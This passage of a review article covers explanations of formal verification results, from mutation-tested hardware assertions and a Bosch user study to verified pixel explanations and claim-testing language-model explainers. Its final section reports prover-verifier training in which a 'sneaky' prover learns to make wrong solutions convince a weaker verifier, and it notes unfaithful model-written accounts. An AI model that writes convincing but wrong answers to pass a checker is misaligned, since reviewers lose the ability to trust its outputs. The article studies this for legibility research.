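Each round uses 20 mutants. If 4 are invalid and the assertions kill 15, the rate is 15/16, or about 94%. If the solver runs out of time on a mutant, that mutant stays in the denominator, which lowers the rate. If the rate is below 85%, the software starts another round.

For six of the seven designs, the assertions ended up killing between 90% and 100% of the mutants. A small processor and a circuit for the SHA3 hash function reached 100% in the first round. Two versions of a serial port stopped at 90%. Their surviving mutants differed from the original designs only in delay annotations, which the formal tool ignores, so no assertion could have killed them.

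The exception was a controller for SDRAM, a type of computer memory, which reached only 36.8% in its best round, the fourth. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that some mutations changed internal timing without causing a visible failure within the 500 cycles that the proof covered. More rounds brought no new kills. They reasonably conclude that a low rate does not necessarily mean the assertions are weak. But a real bug with the same delayed effect would also pass, so a reviewer should ask for another kind of test of the slower behaviour.

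Testing single faults, by changing one value at a time, can also miss a value that matters. Chockler gives the example of one request followed by three grants, under the property that every request eventually gets a grant. Removing any one grant leaves the property true, so the test suggests that none of the grants matters. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts all three as causes. Chockler measures their importance with a "degree of responsibility" of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this value would change the result. Here the other two grants must be removed first, so k is 2 and each grant has a responsibility of 1/3.

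### Whether engineers benefit

Unlike the narrative test, a study at Bosch, the German engineering company, included engineers. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan, and *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reported the results.

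The study dealt with a common source of errors in car design, the splitting of a system's requirements into requirements for its components. A model checker tests whether the components' requirements together still guarantee the original ones. When they don't, Bosch's explainer lists the inconsistent specifications in near-ordinary English, names the components they belong to and highlights the faulty states in the model checker's trace. It also gives the expected values, for instance that one channel of a steering system is "Passive" in a certain state but should be "Master". An algorithm builds the explanation from the violated formula and the trace, without a language model.

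Thirteen engineers with knowledge of formal methods first worked with the model checker's raw output for an airbag system. They then watched a video about the explainer and, within fifteen days, used the tool on an electronic power steering system. The study had no control group because the researchers thought they had little chance of finding 30 to 40 suitable engineers in one company, and they preferred one small group to two tiny ones.

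| Out of 13 engineers | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (power steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Said they understood the output | 6 | 12 |
| Found all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Found all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

Much of the reported benefit is the engineers' own opinion. For example, all 13 agreed that the explanation saved time, but the paper reports no measured times. The task results are more informative, and the last two rows of the table are the most useful, because an engineer could copy the inconsistent specifications from the explanation but would need some understanding to fix them correctly.

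The two systems differed in difficulty, which probably worked against the explainer. Seven engineers called the steering system difficult, while eleven said the airbag system was not. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which a model checker would not do. On the other hand, by the second task the engineers had practised on the same kinds of question and watched another training video. They also knew the researchers had built the explainer, which may have made their opinions more favourable. Without a control group, nobody can say how much each of these mattered, so the rise from 4 correct fixes to 9 is encouraging but does not measure the explainer's effect.

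The engineers were less keen on using the explainer in their current projects. Four leaned towards it, five leaned against it and four had no opinion. Most of those against said it did not fit their existing tools and processes.

The Bosch study also doesn't show what engineers do with a wrong explanation. That matters for language models, since five of the eight accounts generated with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' original prompt were unfaithful. An account that identifies the right signal but the wrong mechanism could lead an engineer to the relevant code and then to an incorrect fix. To find out, researchers would have to give engineers accounts already scored for faithfulness, including some unfaithful ones, and compare those engineers with others who see only the trace.

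Later work uses parts of this design. *UPPAAi* (2026) describes sessions in which Claude works with a model checker and explains the results to users. In one session, Claude introduced faults into a well-known protocol and explained the counterexamples to a learner new to model checking. These sessions are individual cases with no comparison group. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which they randomly assigned programmers to debug with or without language models. Both groups checked their fixes with a program prover. But the experiment compares having a language model with not having one, so it cannot show whether a faithful explanation helps more than an unfaithful one.

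## Computing explanations with a neural-network verifier

Unlike a failed hardware check, an UNSAT result from a neural-network verifier gives the engineer no trace to follow back into the code, and no line of code contains the reason for the network's decision. An explainer can find the reason indirectly by running the verifier many times, letting a different set of input features vary each time. The results show which features, when held fixed, are enough to guarantee the decision, and these features form an abductive explanation.

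*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that diagnoses flu in a 40-year-old patient who weighs 70 kg, sneezes and has a headache. If the network returns "flu" for everyone who sneezes and has a headache, whatever their age and weight, sneezing and headache are an abductive explanation of the diagnosis.

### The query and the explanation

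As before, the verification query is whether the property P holds for every permitted variation x′ in Ω(x). For an image in which no pixel may change by more than ε, the permitted variations are:

Ω(x) = {x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i}

If c is the predicted class and f_i is the network's score for class i, P is:

f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every other class i

A set of features X is an abductive explanation if

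for every x′ in Ω(x): if x′_i = x_i for all i in X, then f(x′) satisfies P

This is the same query on a smaller domain, since the features in X no longer vary, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses this formula without the limit ε, so the features outside X can take any value. That guarantee is stronger, but for images it has to cover a huge number of inputs that no camera would produce. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) therefore limits the variation, as most later work on images does.

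An explanation is minimal if freeing any one of its features (letting it vary) breaks the guarantee, but a smaller explanation may still exist. A minimum explanation has the fewest features of all. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example of a classifier with three features. Fixing features 2 and 3 guarantees the decision and fixing either alone does not, so the pair is minimal. It is not minimum, because fixing feature 1 alone also guarantees the decision. Finding a minimum explanation can mean searching an exponential number of candidates, and most tools find a minimal one instead.

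### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time:

1. Choose an order for the features and fix all of them at their original values.
2. Let the next feature vary, along with every feature freed so far, and run the verifier.
3. If the result is UNSAT, leave the feature free. If the result is SAT, fix the feature again and add it to the explanation.
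4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no features remain.

The algorithm needs only one pass over the features. It adds a feature to the explanation when the verifier finds a counterexample, and that counterexample remains valid after the algorithm frees more features.

An example is a linear model with three features, in which the predicted class leads its only rival by 1.5. Varying feature 1 can reduce this margin by at most 1.0, feature 2 by at most 0.8 and feature 3 by at most 0.4. Because the model is linear, these reductions add up, so a set of features can vary without changing the prediction if its maximum reductions total less than 1.5. The table shows the steps for two feature orders.

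| Order | First check | Second check | Third check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Vary 1: cost 1.0, so free 1 | Vary 1 and 2: cost 1.8, so keep 2 | Vary 1 and 3: cost 1.4, so free 3 | Feature 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Vary 2: cost 0.8, so free 2 | Vary 2 and 3: cost 1.2, so free 3 | Vary 1, 2 and 3: cost 2.2, so keep 1 | Feature 1 |

Both explanations are correct and minimal, so minimal explanations are not unique. A rerun with a different order can give a different explanation, which matters for any measure of stability.

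The example also shows why a tool can't check features separately and then free all the ones that pass. Each of the three features can vary alone without changing the decision, so such a tool would free all three and report that no feature needs to be fixed. But when the three vary together, they can reduce the margin by 2.2 and flip the decision. To free a batch of features, the tool needs a certificate for the whole batch.

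Papers on this subject often call the freed features "irrelevant", which is easy to misread. With the order 1, 2, 3, the algorithm frees feature 1, even though that feature can affect the margin more than any other. Feature 1 is irrelevant only in the sense that it can't change the decision while feature 2 stays fixed. A reviewer who takes the explanation as a list of everything that matters would wrongly conclude that feature 1 doesn't matter.

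### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX applies the deletion algorithm to images and uses a heuristic to order the pixels. It alters one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and tries to free the pixels with the smallest effect first. In the three-feature example, this would probably give the order 3, 2, 1 and leave feature 1, the most influential, as the explanation.

Wu and colleagues compared the sensitivity order with a random one on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). On MNIST, the average explanation had 181 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294 with a random one. The gap was smaller on GTSRB, with 357 pixels for the sensitivity order and 384 for a random one.

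VeriX also produces a counterexample for every pixel in the explanation without extra computation, because a pixel joins the explanation only when the verifier finds one. For a handwritten 1, some pixels had counterexamples that the network classified as an 8, others as a 5 or a 2. Many of these pixels were in the black background. They matter because white pixels there could turn the digit into another one, though they can look strange on a map of important pixels to a reviewer who doesn't know this.

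These explanations are slow to compute. Explaining an MNIST image takes 784 solver calls, and for the piecewise-linear networks that these tools handle, each call solves an NP-complete problem. VeriX took nearly three minutes per MNIST image and about fourteen minutes per traffic sign.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, which uses a binary search to reduce the number of verifier calls. It splits the ordered list of pixels in half and checks whether the whole first half can vary at once. If so, a single call replaces hundreds. If not, it splits that half again and continues. Because each check covers the whole batch jointly, the guarantee is sound, and the explanation is the same as with one-by-one deletion in the same order. In the worst case, where no pixel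 can vary, the binary search makes more calls than one-by-one deletion, but it makes fewer on these images because most of their pixels can vary.

To show that the predicted class keeps the highest score, the verifier must compare it with every other class, so VeriX+ starts with the most likely alternative and stops at the first failure. VeriX+ also tries to free pixels in a better order than the older heuristic, which did not take ε into account. For each pixel, it computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel varied by up to ε, then starts with the pixels that have the smallest effect.

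On a small convolutional network for MNIST, these changes reduced the average time from 439 seconds to 42 and the explanation size from 106 pixels to 101. For the traffic-sign version, the explanation shrank more, from 569 pixels to 356, and the time fell from 1,898 seconds to 251. For one 30 mph sign, the older method picked pixels scattered over the background, while the new explanation centred on the number.

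Wu and colleagues also adapted the QuickXplain algorithm, which checks both halves before splitting either and can find smaller explanations. With the better order, though, its explanations were less than one pixel smaller on average for each of the six networks, and it took 13% to 33% longer, so it hardly seems worth using.

The explainer can also skip some calls to the exact solver. Gomes and colleagues first compute a rough range for every neuron's value. If these ranges prove that a feature can vary, the explainer doesn't run the exact solver. Otherwise, it uses the ranges to simplify the solver's problem. This reduced explanation time by up to 89%, with the largest reductions on the larger networks.

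### FAME's batch certificate

FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, replaces most exact verifier calls with linear bounds. It encloses each nonlinear step of the network between two straight lines, then combines these lines into an upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. The bound is linear in the input, so the effects of different features add up as in the three-feature example.

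For a rival class i, let b_i be the value of this bound at the original image. It is negative when the predicted class is safely ahead. Let c_ij be the most that varying feature j can add to the bound. The batch certificate for a set of features A is

Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of b_i + Σ c_ij, summed over j in A

If Φ(A) ≤ 0, no other class can overtake the predicted class, and FAME can free all of A at once. In the three-feature example, b is −1.5. Freeing features 1 and 3 gives −1.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 = −0.1, which passes, but freeing all three gives 0.7, which fails. A solver that returns only SAT or UNSAT for each feature doesn't provide the amounts needed for this sum.

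FAME then looks for the largest set of features that passes. Each rival class has a budget of −b_i, and the freed features' total contribution must not exceed any rival's budget. This is a knapsack problem with several limits, which is NP-hard when there are more than two classes. FAME instead uses a greedy step that expresses each feature's contribution as a share of each rival's budget and starts with the feature whose largest share is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two rivals, whose budgets are 10 and 20.

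| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (20%) | 8 (40%) | 40% |
| 2 | 7 (70%) | 4 (20%) | 70% |
| 3 | 3 (30%) | 3 (15%) | 30% |

The greedy step frees feature 3 first, then feature 1, for total costs of 5 and 11. Also freeing feature 2 would raise the cost for rival 1 to 12, above its budget, so feature 2 stays fixed. In the experiments, a single greedy round ran about 9 to 13 times as fast as an exact optimiser, and its explanations had at most about nine more features.

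Linear bounds are loose when many features vary at once, so a single round may free too few features. FAME tightens the bounds by assuming that at most m features vary, without fixing which ones, and then frees a batch of at most m. It recomputes the bounds with the freed batch included and repeats, trying different values of m, until it can free no more. Finally, it tests the remaining features with the same kind of bound.

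These repeated rounds matter most on deeper networks. On ResNet-2B, a network for small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, one round freed fewer than 6 pixels on average and repeated rounds freed 476. The exact method ran out of time or memory, but FAME took about 32 minutes per image, and the explanation still covered more than half the picture. The reported average for the full procedure is lower, at 241 freed pixels, which is puzzling because the final step can only free more.

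### How FAME compares with VeriX+

The table gives average explanation sizes and times on four small networks. FC stands for fully connected and CNN for convolutional. In the last column, VeriX+ takes FAME's result and tries to shrink it with exact checks.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
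| MNIST-CNN | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times as fast on GTSRB-CNN. On GTSRB-FC, however, FAME's explanations were larger, and the exact checks hardly shrank them, so Boumazouza and colleagues' claim of consistent gains in explanation size is too strong. FAME's explanations can be larger because the two methods may reach different minimal explanations of different sizes.

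On GTSRB-FC, explanations averaged 243 features after a single greedy round but 333 after repeated rounds. More rounds should free more features and shrink the explanations, so the sizes for this network need checking.

The size comparison on MNIST is also weak. Boumazouza and colleagues reran VeriX+ with the same ε on networks that its developers had trained, and got explanations of 280 and 160 pixels. Wu and colleagues had reported 180 and 101, which are smaller than FAME's. The hardware differed, but that alone doesn't explain the difference in size. The evidence for FAME's speed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its explanations are smaller.

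### Abstract and true minimality

When the linear bounds can't certify freeing a feature, there may be a real counterexample, or the bounds may be too loose. FAME keeps the feature in both cases. Its explanations are "abstract minimal", meaning that the bounds cannot certify freeing any one of the remaining features. A truly minimal explanation has a real counterexample for each feature.

Suppose that in the three-feature example the bound overstates the effect of feature 1 as 1.2 instead of 1.0. With the order 1, 2, 3, the tool frees feature 1, keeps feature 2 fixed because freeing it would bring the total to 2.0, and keeps feature 3 fixed because freeing it would bring the total to 1.6. The resulting explanation, features 2 and 3, is correct because fixing both guarantees the decision, but an exact solver would find that feature 3 can vary as well.

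In FAME's experiments, exact checking removed about nine pixels from the average explanation on MNIST-CNN and less than one feature on each of the other three networks. So for small networks, the loose bounds add few unnecessary features. Nobody has measured the effect on ResNet-2B, because the exact solver couldn't finish.

The effect was much larger in an older comparison. When Wu, Wu and Barrett replaced the exact solver in VeriX with bounds alone, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331. FAME's repeated tightening is probably one reason it does better.

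### Smaller networks and unfinished queries

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the search with abstraction refinement, a technique from model checking. They merge neurons that behave alike to form a much smaller network. For each class, this network outputs a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. If fixing a set of features guarantees the decision in the small network, fixing the same features also guarantees it in the original.

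An explanation that is sufficient in the original network may not be sufficient in the merged one. In the paper's toy network, fixing feature 3 is enough in the original, but in the merged network the predicted class's score ranges from 17 to 59 and its rival's from 4 to 28. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. The algorithm then tries the merged network's counterexample on the original. If it changes the original's decision, the feature being tested must stay fixed. Otherwise, the merging caused the failure, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the toy network, one split narrows the ranges to 37–55 and 8–22, and the check passes.

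Given enough time, this approach reaches the same minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm. It took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs), and 56% less on GTSRB. Explaining one GTSRB traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average. The approach is more useful when time is limited. With 100 seconds per MNIST image, it reduced the explanation to 204 pixels on average, while ordinary deletion reduced it to 409.

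On still larger networks, many queries never finish. The usual algorithm then keeps the feature being tested, so the explanation mixes features that can change the decision with features that the solver could not settle. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* presents FaVeX, a method that separates the two by sorting features into those it can free, those with a counterexample and those that remain unknown.

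In a nine-feature example, the usual method keeps features 6, 7 and 9, but it has a counterexample only for feature 6 because the solver timed out on the other two. FaVeX marks feature 7 as unknown and keeps letting it vary in later checks. This larger search space allows it to find counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The explanation grows from three features to four, but the reviewer knows that three of them can change the decision.

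For one MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, the usual explanation covered a large part of the image. The pixels with counterexamples formed a small group that indicated a recognisable change in the digit's shape. This is only one example, but it suggests displaying these pixels first and the unknown ones only if the reviewer asks.

### Explanations about one particular mistake

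All of these methods protect the decision against every rival class, although some mistakes matter far more than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a stop sign in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. Misreading it as "no passing" is bad, but misreading it as a 60 km/h speed limit could be catastrophic. An explanation that covers all rivals may mostly reflect the "no passing" sign, because the network makes that mistake more easily.

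ViTaX lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the features by how strongly they affect a switch to that class, then uses a binary search to find the largest number of top-ranked features that can vary together while the verifier can still rule out the switch. If the verifier can rule it out for the top five features but not the top six, the explanation is those five. This means that even if these five features change by up to ε, the network will not prefer "60 km/h" to "stop".

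ViTaX varies the highlighted pixels and fixes the rest. An abductive explanation does the reverse, so its highlighted pixels mean almost the opposite. A pipeline that uses both tools should label their images clearly, because a reviewer could easily mistake one for the other. ViTaX's basic condition also compares only the original class with the chosen one, so its guarantee doesn't rule out a third class scoring higher than both.

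### What the guarantee is worth to a reviewer

The guarantee is an advantage over heuristic methods. Bassan and colleagues tested two heuristics that also look for a set of features sufficient for the decision, but do so by sampling. One of them, Anchors, took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10 were sufficient when checked. The other, SIS, did no better. Neither method guarantees that its explanation holds for every permitted variation, but a reviewer who sees a neat patch of highlighted pixels may well assume that it does.

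The guarantee covers only one input, one ε and one property. Wu and colleagues use a handwritten 0 to show how much the explanation depends on ε. At an ε of 1%, every pixel can vary and the explanation is empty, while at 5% it contains enough pixels to show the shape of the 0. Both results are correct, so the reviewer has to see ε next to the explanation. The guarantee also doesn't cover a sign that is slightly rotated or has a sticker on it, because these changes alter some pixels by far more than ε.

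The guarantee also does not imply that the decision is correct. VeriX explains wrong classifications as rigorously as right ones. The size of the explanation may still help a pipeline find errors. On a fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions and 399 for incorrect ones. They also trained a simple classifier on explanation size and the network's confidence. On test images from a sample in which half of the decisions were wrong, it distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones with 82% accuracy for MNIST and 73% for traffic signs.

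A pipeline can send decisions with unusually large explanations to a reviewer without anyone having to read the explanations. But the network's confidence was also a competitive signal, and it takes almost no computation. Explanation size had a clearer advantage over confidence in spotting images of the wrong kind, such as a traffic sign given to a digit classifier.

Readability is a bigger problem. FAME's average explanation on MNIST-FC has 225 pixels, more than a quarter of the image. A reviewer who looks at such a map can't reason about 225 separate conditions. Training a network to resist small perturbations helps somewhat. In one comparison by Wu, Li and colleagues, it reduced the average explanation for correct decisions from 177 pixels to 128.

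Boumazouza and colleagues argue that among sufficient explanations, a smaller one is strictly better, because the verifier already guarantees their correctness. Size is a reasonable way to rank algorithms, but it is only a proxy for usefulness. In the three-feature example, both explanations have one feature, but only one contains the feature with the largest effect. FaVeX's explanation grew from three features to four and became more informative.

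Engineers who maintain a network have the strongest reason to use these tools now. Wu, Wu and Barrett applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline. The explanation included the line and a patch of taxiway at the bottom of the image, apparently because the network also relies on the line's absence there. An engineer can investigate this by collecting images with marks or shadows in that spot.

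There seems to be no published user study of formal explanations for neural networks, so it is unclear whether they help reviewers who accept or reject single decisions. Wu, Li and colleagues list usefulness to humans as future work. A first study could compare the full pixel map with a few counterexample images. The counterexamples are probably easier to use, because a reviewer can quickly judge whether a slightly altered stop sign still looks like a stop sign.

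## Building a language-model explainer whose claims are checked

A map of 225 highlighted pixels is hard to use even when a solver guarantees it, and most explanation tools produce equally technical output. Language models can help by choosing a suitable tool for a question and putting the result into words. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built for people who did not know which explanation method to choose or how to interpret its results. In the paper's evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model. This suggests that they found it convenient, but it doesn't show that the explanations were faithful.

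### How the text can go wrong

SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, gives each feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to a prediction. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists six recent systems that turn such numbers into prose.

The prose can misreport the numbers. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows a narrative about one student with three such errors. It gives the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, reverses the effect of weekend drinking on the prediction, and swaps the importance of going out and past failures. To catch these errors, a language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The language model that wrote the narrative then revises it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best version of this system reduced the number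 of unfaithful narratives by 90% after three rounds.

"Unfaithful" here means only that the text disagrees with the SHAP table. *SimXAI* (2026) calls this kind of agreement "response-to-tool faithfulness" and separates it from the tool's own faithfulness to the target model. He and Martens assume the latter. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for complex models. It cites earlier work in which some explanation methods gave similar results even after researchers had changed the model's parameters, so those results can't be describing what the model computes.

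Suppose SHAP gives a high score to some nearby iron in a video game, but the score is mostly noise. A language model might then write that the player made a pickaxe to mine the iron. This explanation agrees with the SHAP table, so it would pass He and Martens's check. It is also more misleading than the score, because it turns a number that an expert might have doubted into a reason that sounds like common sense.

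### How FAX tests a draft

Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), the system that Kim and colleagues built, checks the text against the target model itself. In the main experiments, the target models play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each one is a policy π, a neural network that takes the state of the game, s, and chooses an action, π(s). The state has 104 named features, which include the player's surroundings and inventory. FAX answers a user's question about an action in five stages:

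1. **Plan.** The language model reads the question, the state and the policy's action, and decides which tools to use.
2. **Run the tools.** SHAP scores the features. MACE searches for a similar state in which the policy would act differently. HIGHLIGHTS picks out the five most important moments of the game. State Editing changes chosen features and runs the policy on the result.
3. **Draft.** The language model writes an explanation from the tools' output.
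4. **Check.** The language model splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones.
5. **Answer.** The language model writes the final explanation from the draft and the test results.

The paper's example of a claim is "The agent chose to make a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron." This sounds right because a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. In the checking stage, the language model first checks where the claim came from. If the only support is a SHAP score or the language model's knowledge of the game, the claim needs a test. The language model also compares the claim with the state, for instance to check whether a resource the draft calls missing is present.

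It then plans a test that could disprove the claim. Here it can remove the iron-related features from s to get an edited state s′, then run the policy on s′.

| What the policy does without the iron | Status of the claim | Final explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still makes the pickaxe | Refuted | Drops or rewrites the claim |
| Acts differently, as the claim predicts | Corroborated | Keeps the claim |
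| Nothing clear, or the edit is invalid | Inconclusive | Omits the claim or marks it as uncertain |

Kim and colleagues use this claim only to illustrate the method and don't report the result of its test. FAX allows up to three tool calls per claim. Only State Editing and MACE can serve as tests, because both report what the policy did. The statement "in state s′, the policy chooses action a" is true exactly when π(s′) = a.

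Judging the claim from that fact is less reliable. If the policy still makes the pickaxe with no iron in view, it may be preparing to mine iron that it usually finds later. It may also have two reasons to make the pickaxe, each sufficient alone, so removing one changes nothing. Beer and colleagues met the same problem in hardware traces. In either case, FAX could drop a true claim. Explainers can avoid some of these errors by writing claims that a test can settle directly, such as "with no iron nearby, the policy would not make a pickaxe here".

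FAX also relies on the language model to follow the test results. The model assigns each claim's status, then writes the final explanation with the whole conversation, including the untested draft, in its context. In a stricter design, ordinary software would compare the predicted action with the actual one and delete the refuted claims.

### Results on the game benchmark

Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to evaluate FAX. They trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two of these policies can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain that action. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question, such as why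 the policy doesn't run away from monsters or when it will sleep.

A language model reads each explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction pairs an edit to the state with the action the policy should then take. Software makes the edit and runs the policy, and the faithfulness score is the share of predictions that match the policy's action. This is a form of counterfactual simulatability with a language model as the observer. A model also rates the explanations for informativeness and fluency.

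| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no fixed stages | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the checking stage | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The strongest competitor, at 0.20, was the tools' raw output without a language model's explanation. Having a language model put that output into words made it far more fluent but no more faithful. A reviewer could not have identified the FAX explanations by their style, since every method with a language model scored at least 0.96 for fluency.

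The reflection version shows that rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain, which suggests that asking a language model to reconsider its explanation doesn't work as a check. This version started from the same plans, tool outputs and drafts as FAX, but the language model only considered which parts of the draft to keep, revise or remove. When Kim and colleagues scored the versions together, reflection did no better than the unrevised draft, while FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection on average and beat it in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

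It is less certain that FAX's gain comes from testing specific claims. FAX also runs the policy more often than the other versions, and Kim and colleagues did not compare it with a version that got the same number of extra runs without aiming them at claims. The scoring may also favor FAX, because its explanations can mention the results of its own edits, and the language model that writes the predictions can reuse those results as predictions. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they do not describe doing this for Crafter.

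The tests also differ between explanations because they depend on what each one claims. An explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. The informativeness score helps identify explanations with little content, but it doesn't fully control for difficulty. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a set of test states shared by all explanations, which would also reduce the advantage of repeating FAX's own edits.

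Another weakness is that the same language model, Qwen3-32B, writes both the explanations and the predictions. It can misread an explanation, propose an impossible edit or rely on its own knowledge of the game. The scores depend noticeably on the predictions. FAX's explanations scored 0.46 in the main evaluation, 0.40 when the same model wrote new predictions, and 0.28 when a smaller model wrote them. FAX scored highest each time, so the evidence for its lead is stronger than the evidence for its exact score.

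Even at 0.46, more than half of the predictions fail. Some fail because of errors by the language model that wrote them, so the failure rate doesn't show that more than half of the statements in the explanations are false. But it is a poor result for anyone who wants to use the explanations to predict what the policy will do. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better.

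The checking stage also multiplies FAX's token use by 2.6, to about 38,700 tokens per question. The stage requires a target model that it can run repeatedly and an input that it can edit sensibly. Contract review meets both conditions, since software can delete the governing-law clause and run the question again. This would show whether the answer depended on the clause, but not whether a later amendment had replaced it.

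### When knowledge of the task is enough

FAX's advantage disappears on the tabular benchmarks used for earlier conversational explainers. These cover diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, and the target models are tree-based classifiers. Kim and colleagues asked 12 questions per dataset and tested whether each edit moved the classifier's predicted probability in the direction the explanation implied. A random explanation would score about 0.5.

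| Method | Original classifier | Classifier retrained without its most important feature |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| FAX without the checking stage | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| FAX | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| TalkToModel | 0.65 | 0.65 |

On the original classifiers, a language model with no tools for examining them scored best, although it also lacked the dataset description that FAX received. It could do well because a diabetes classifier mostly learns relationships that are already part of a language model's general knowledge, for instance that high glucose means a higher risk. An explanation based on that knowledge predicts the classifier's behaviour even if nobody has examined the classifier.

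To test this, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, the number of prior crimes and the loan amount) and retrained the classifiers. The language model without tools could still be expected to mention glucose, even though the new classifier could not use it. The language model's average score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same.

The size of the fall is unclear because the paper reports the new score as 0.60 in its tables and 0.68 in its text. The effect also varied by dataset, with the score falling sharply on the reoffending data but rising from 0.71 to 0.79 on the diabetes data, even though glucose had been removed. The retraining experiment therefore only modestly supports the explanation. The high score on the original classifiers is a stronger reason to distrust these benchmarks, since an explainer that has never examined the target model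 should not rank first on a test of faithfulness.

This explainer came last on Crafter, with a score of 0.14. Any team that builds a faithfulness test should include one like it as a baseline. If the baseline scores about as well as the real explainers, the test is measuring knowledge of the task. A contract test could easily have this weakness, because anyone can guess that a model relied on the governing-law clause when it named the governing law.

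### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer who can retrain the target model can also train it to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, develops this approach and calls a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check. A legible solution helps a reviewer check whether the answer is right, but it may not describe how the model found it. FAX instead helps engineers understand why the model acted as it did.

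Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model on grade-school maths and rewarded only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The remedy borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. For Kirchner and colleagues it is a small language model, which scores how convincing a solution is. Ideally, the prover and verifier would meet two conditions:

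- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** for every problem, the verifier rejects any incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Neural networks can only approximate these conditions. Training alternates between the two models, using problems with known answers. First, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then the prover learns to play two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution in the "helpful" role and an incorrect one in the "sneaky" role. The new solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

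The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

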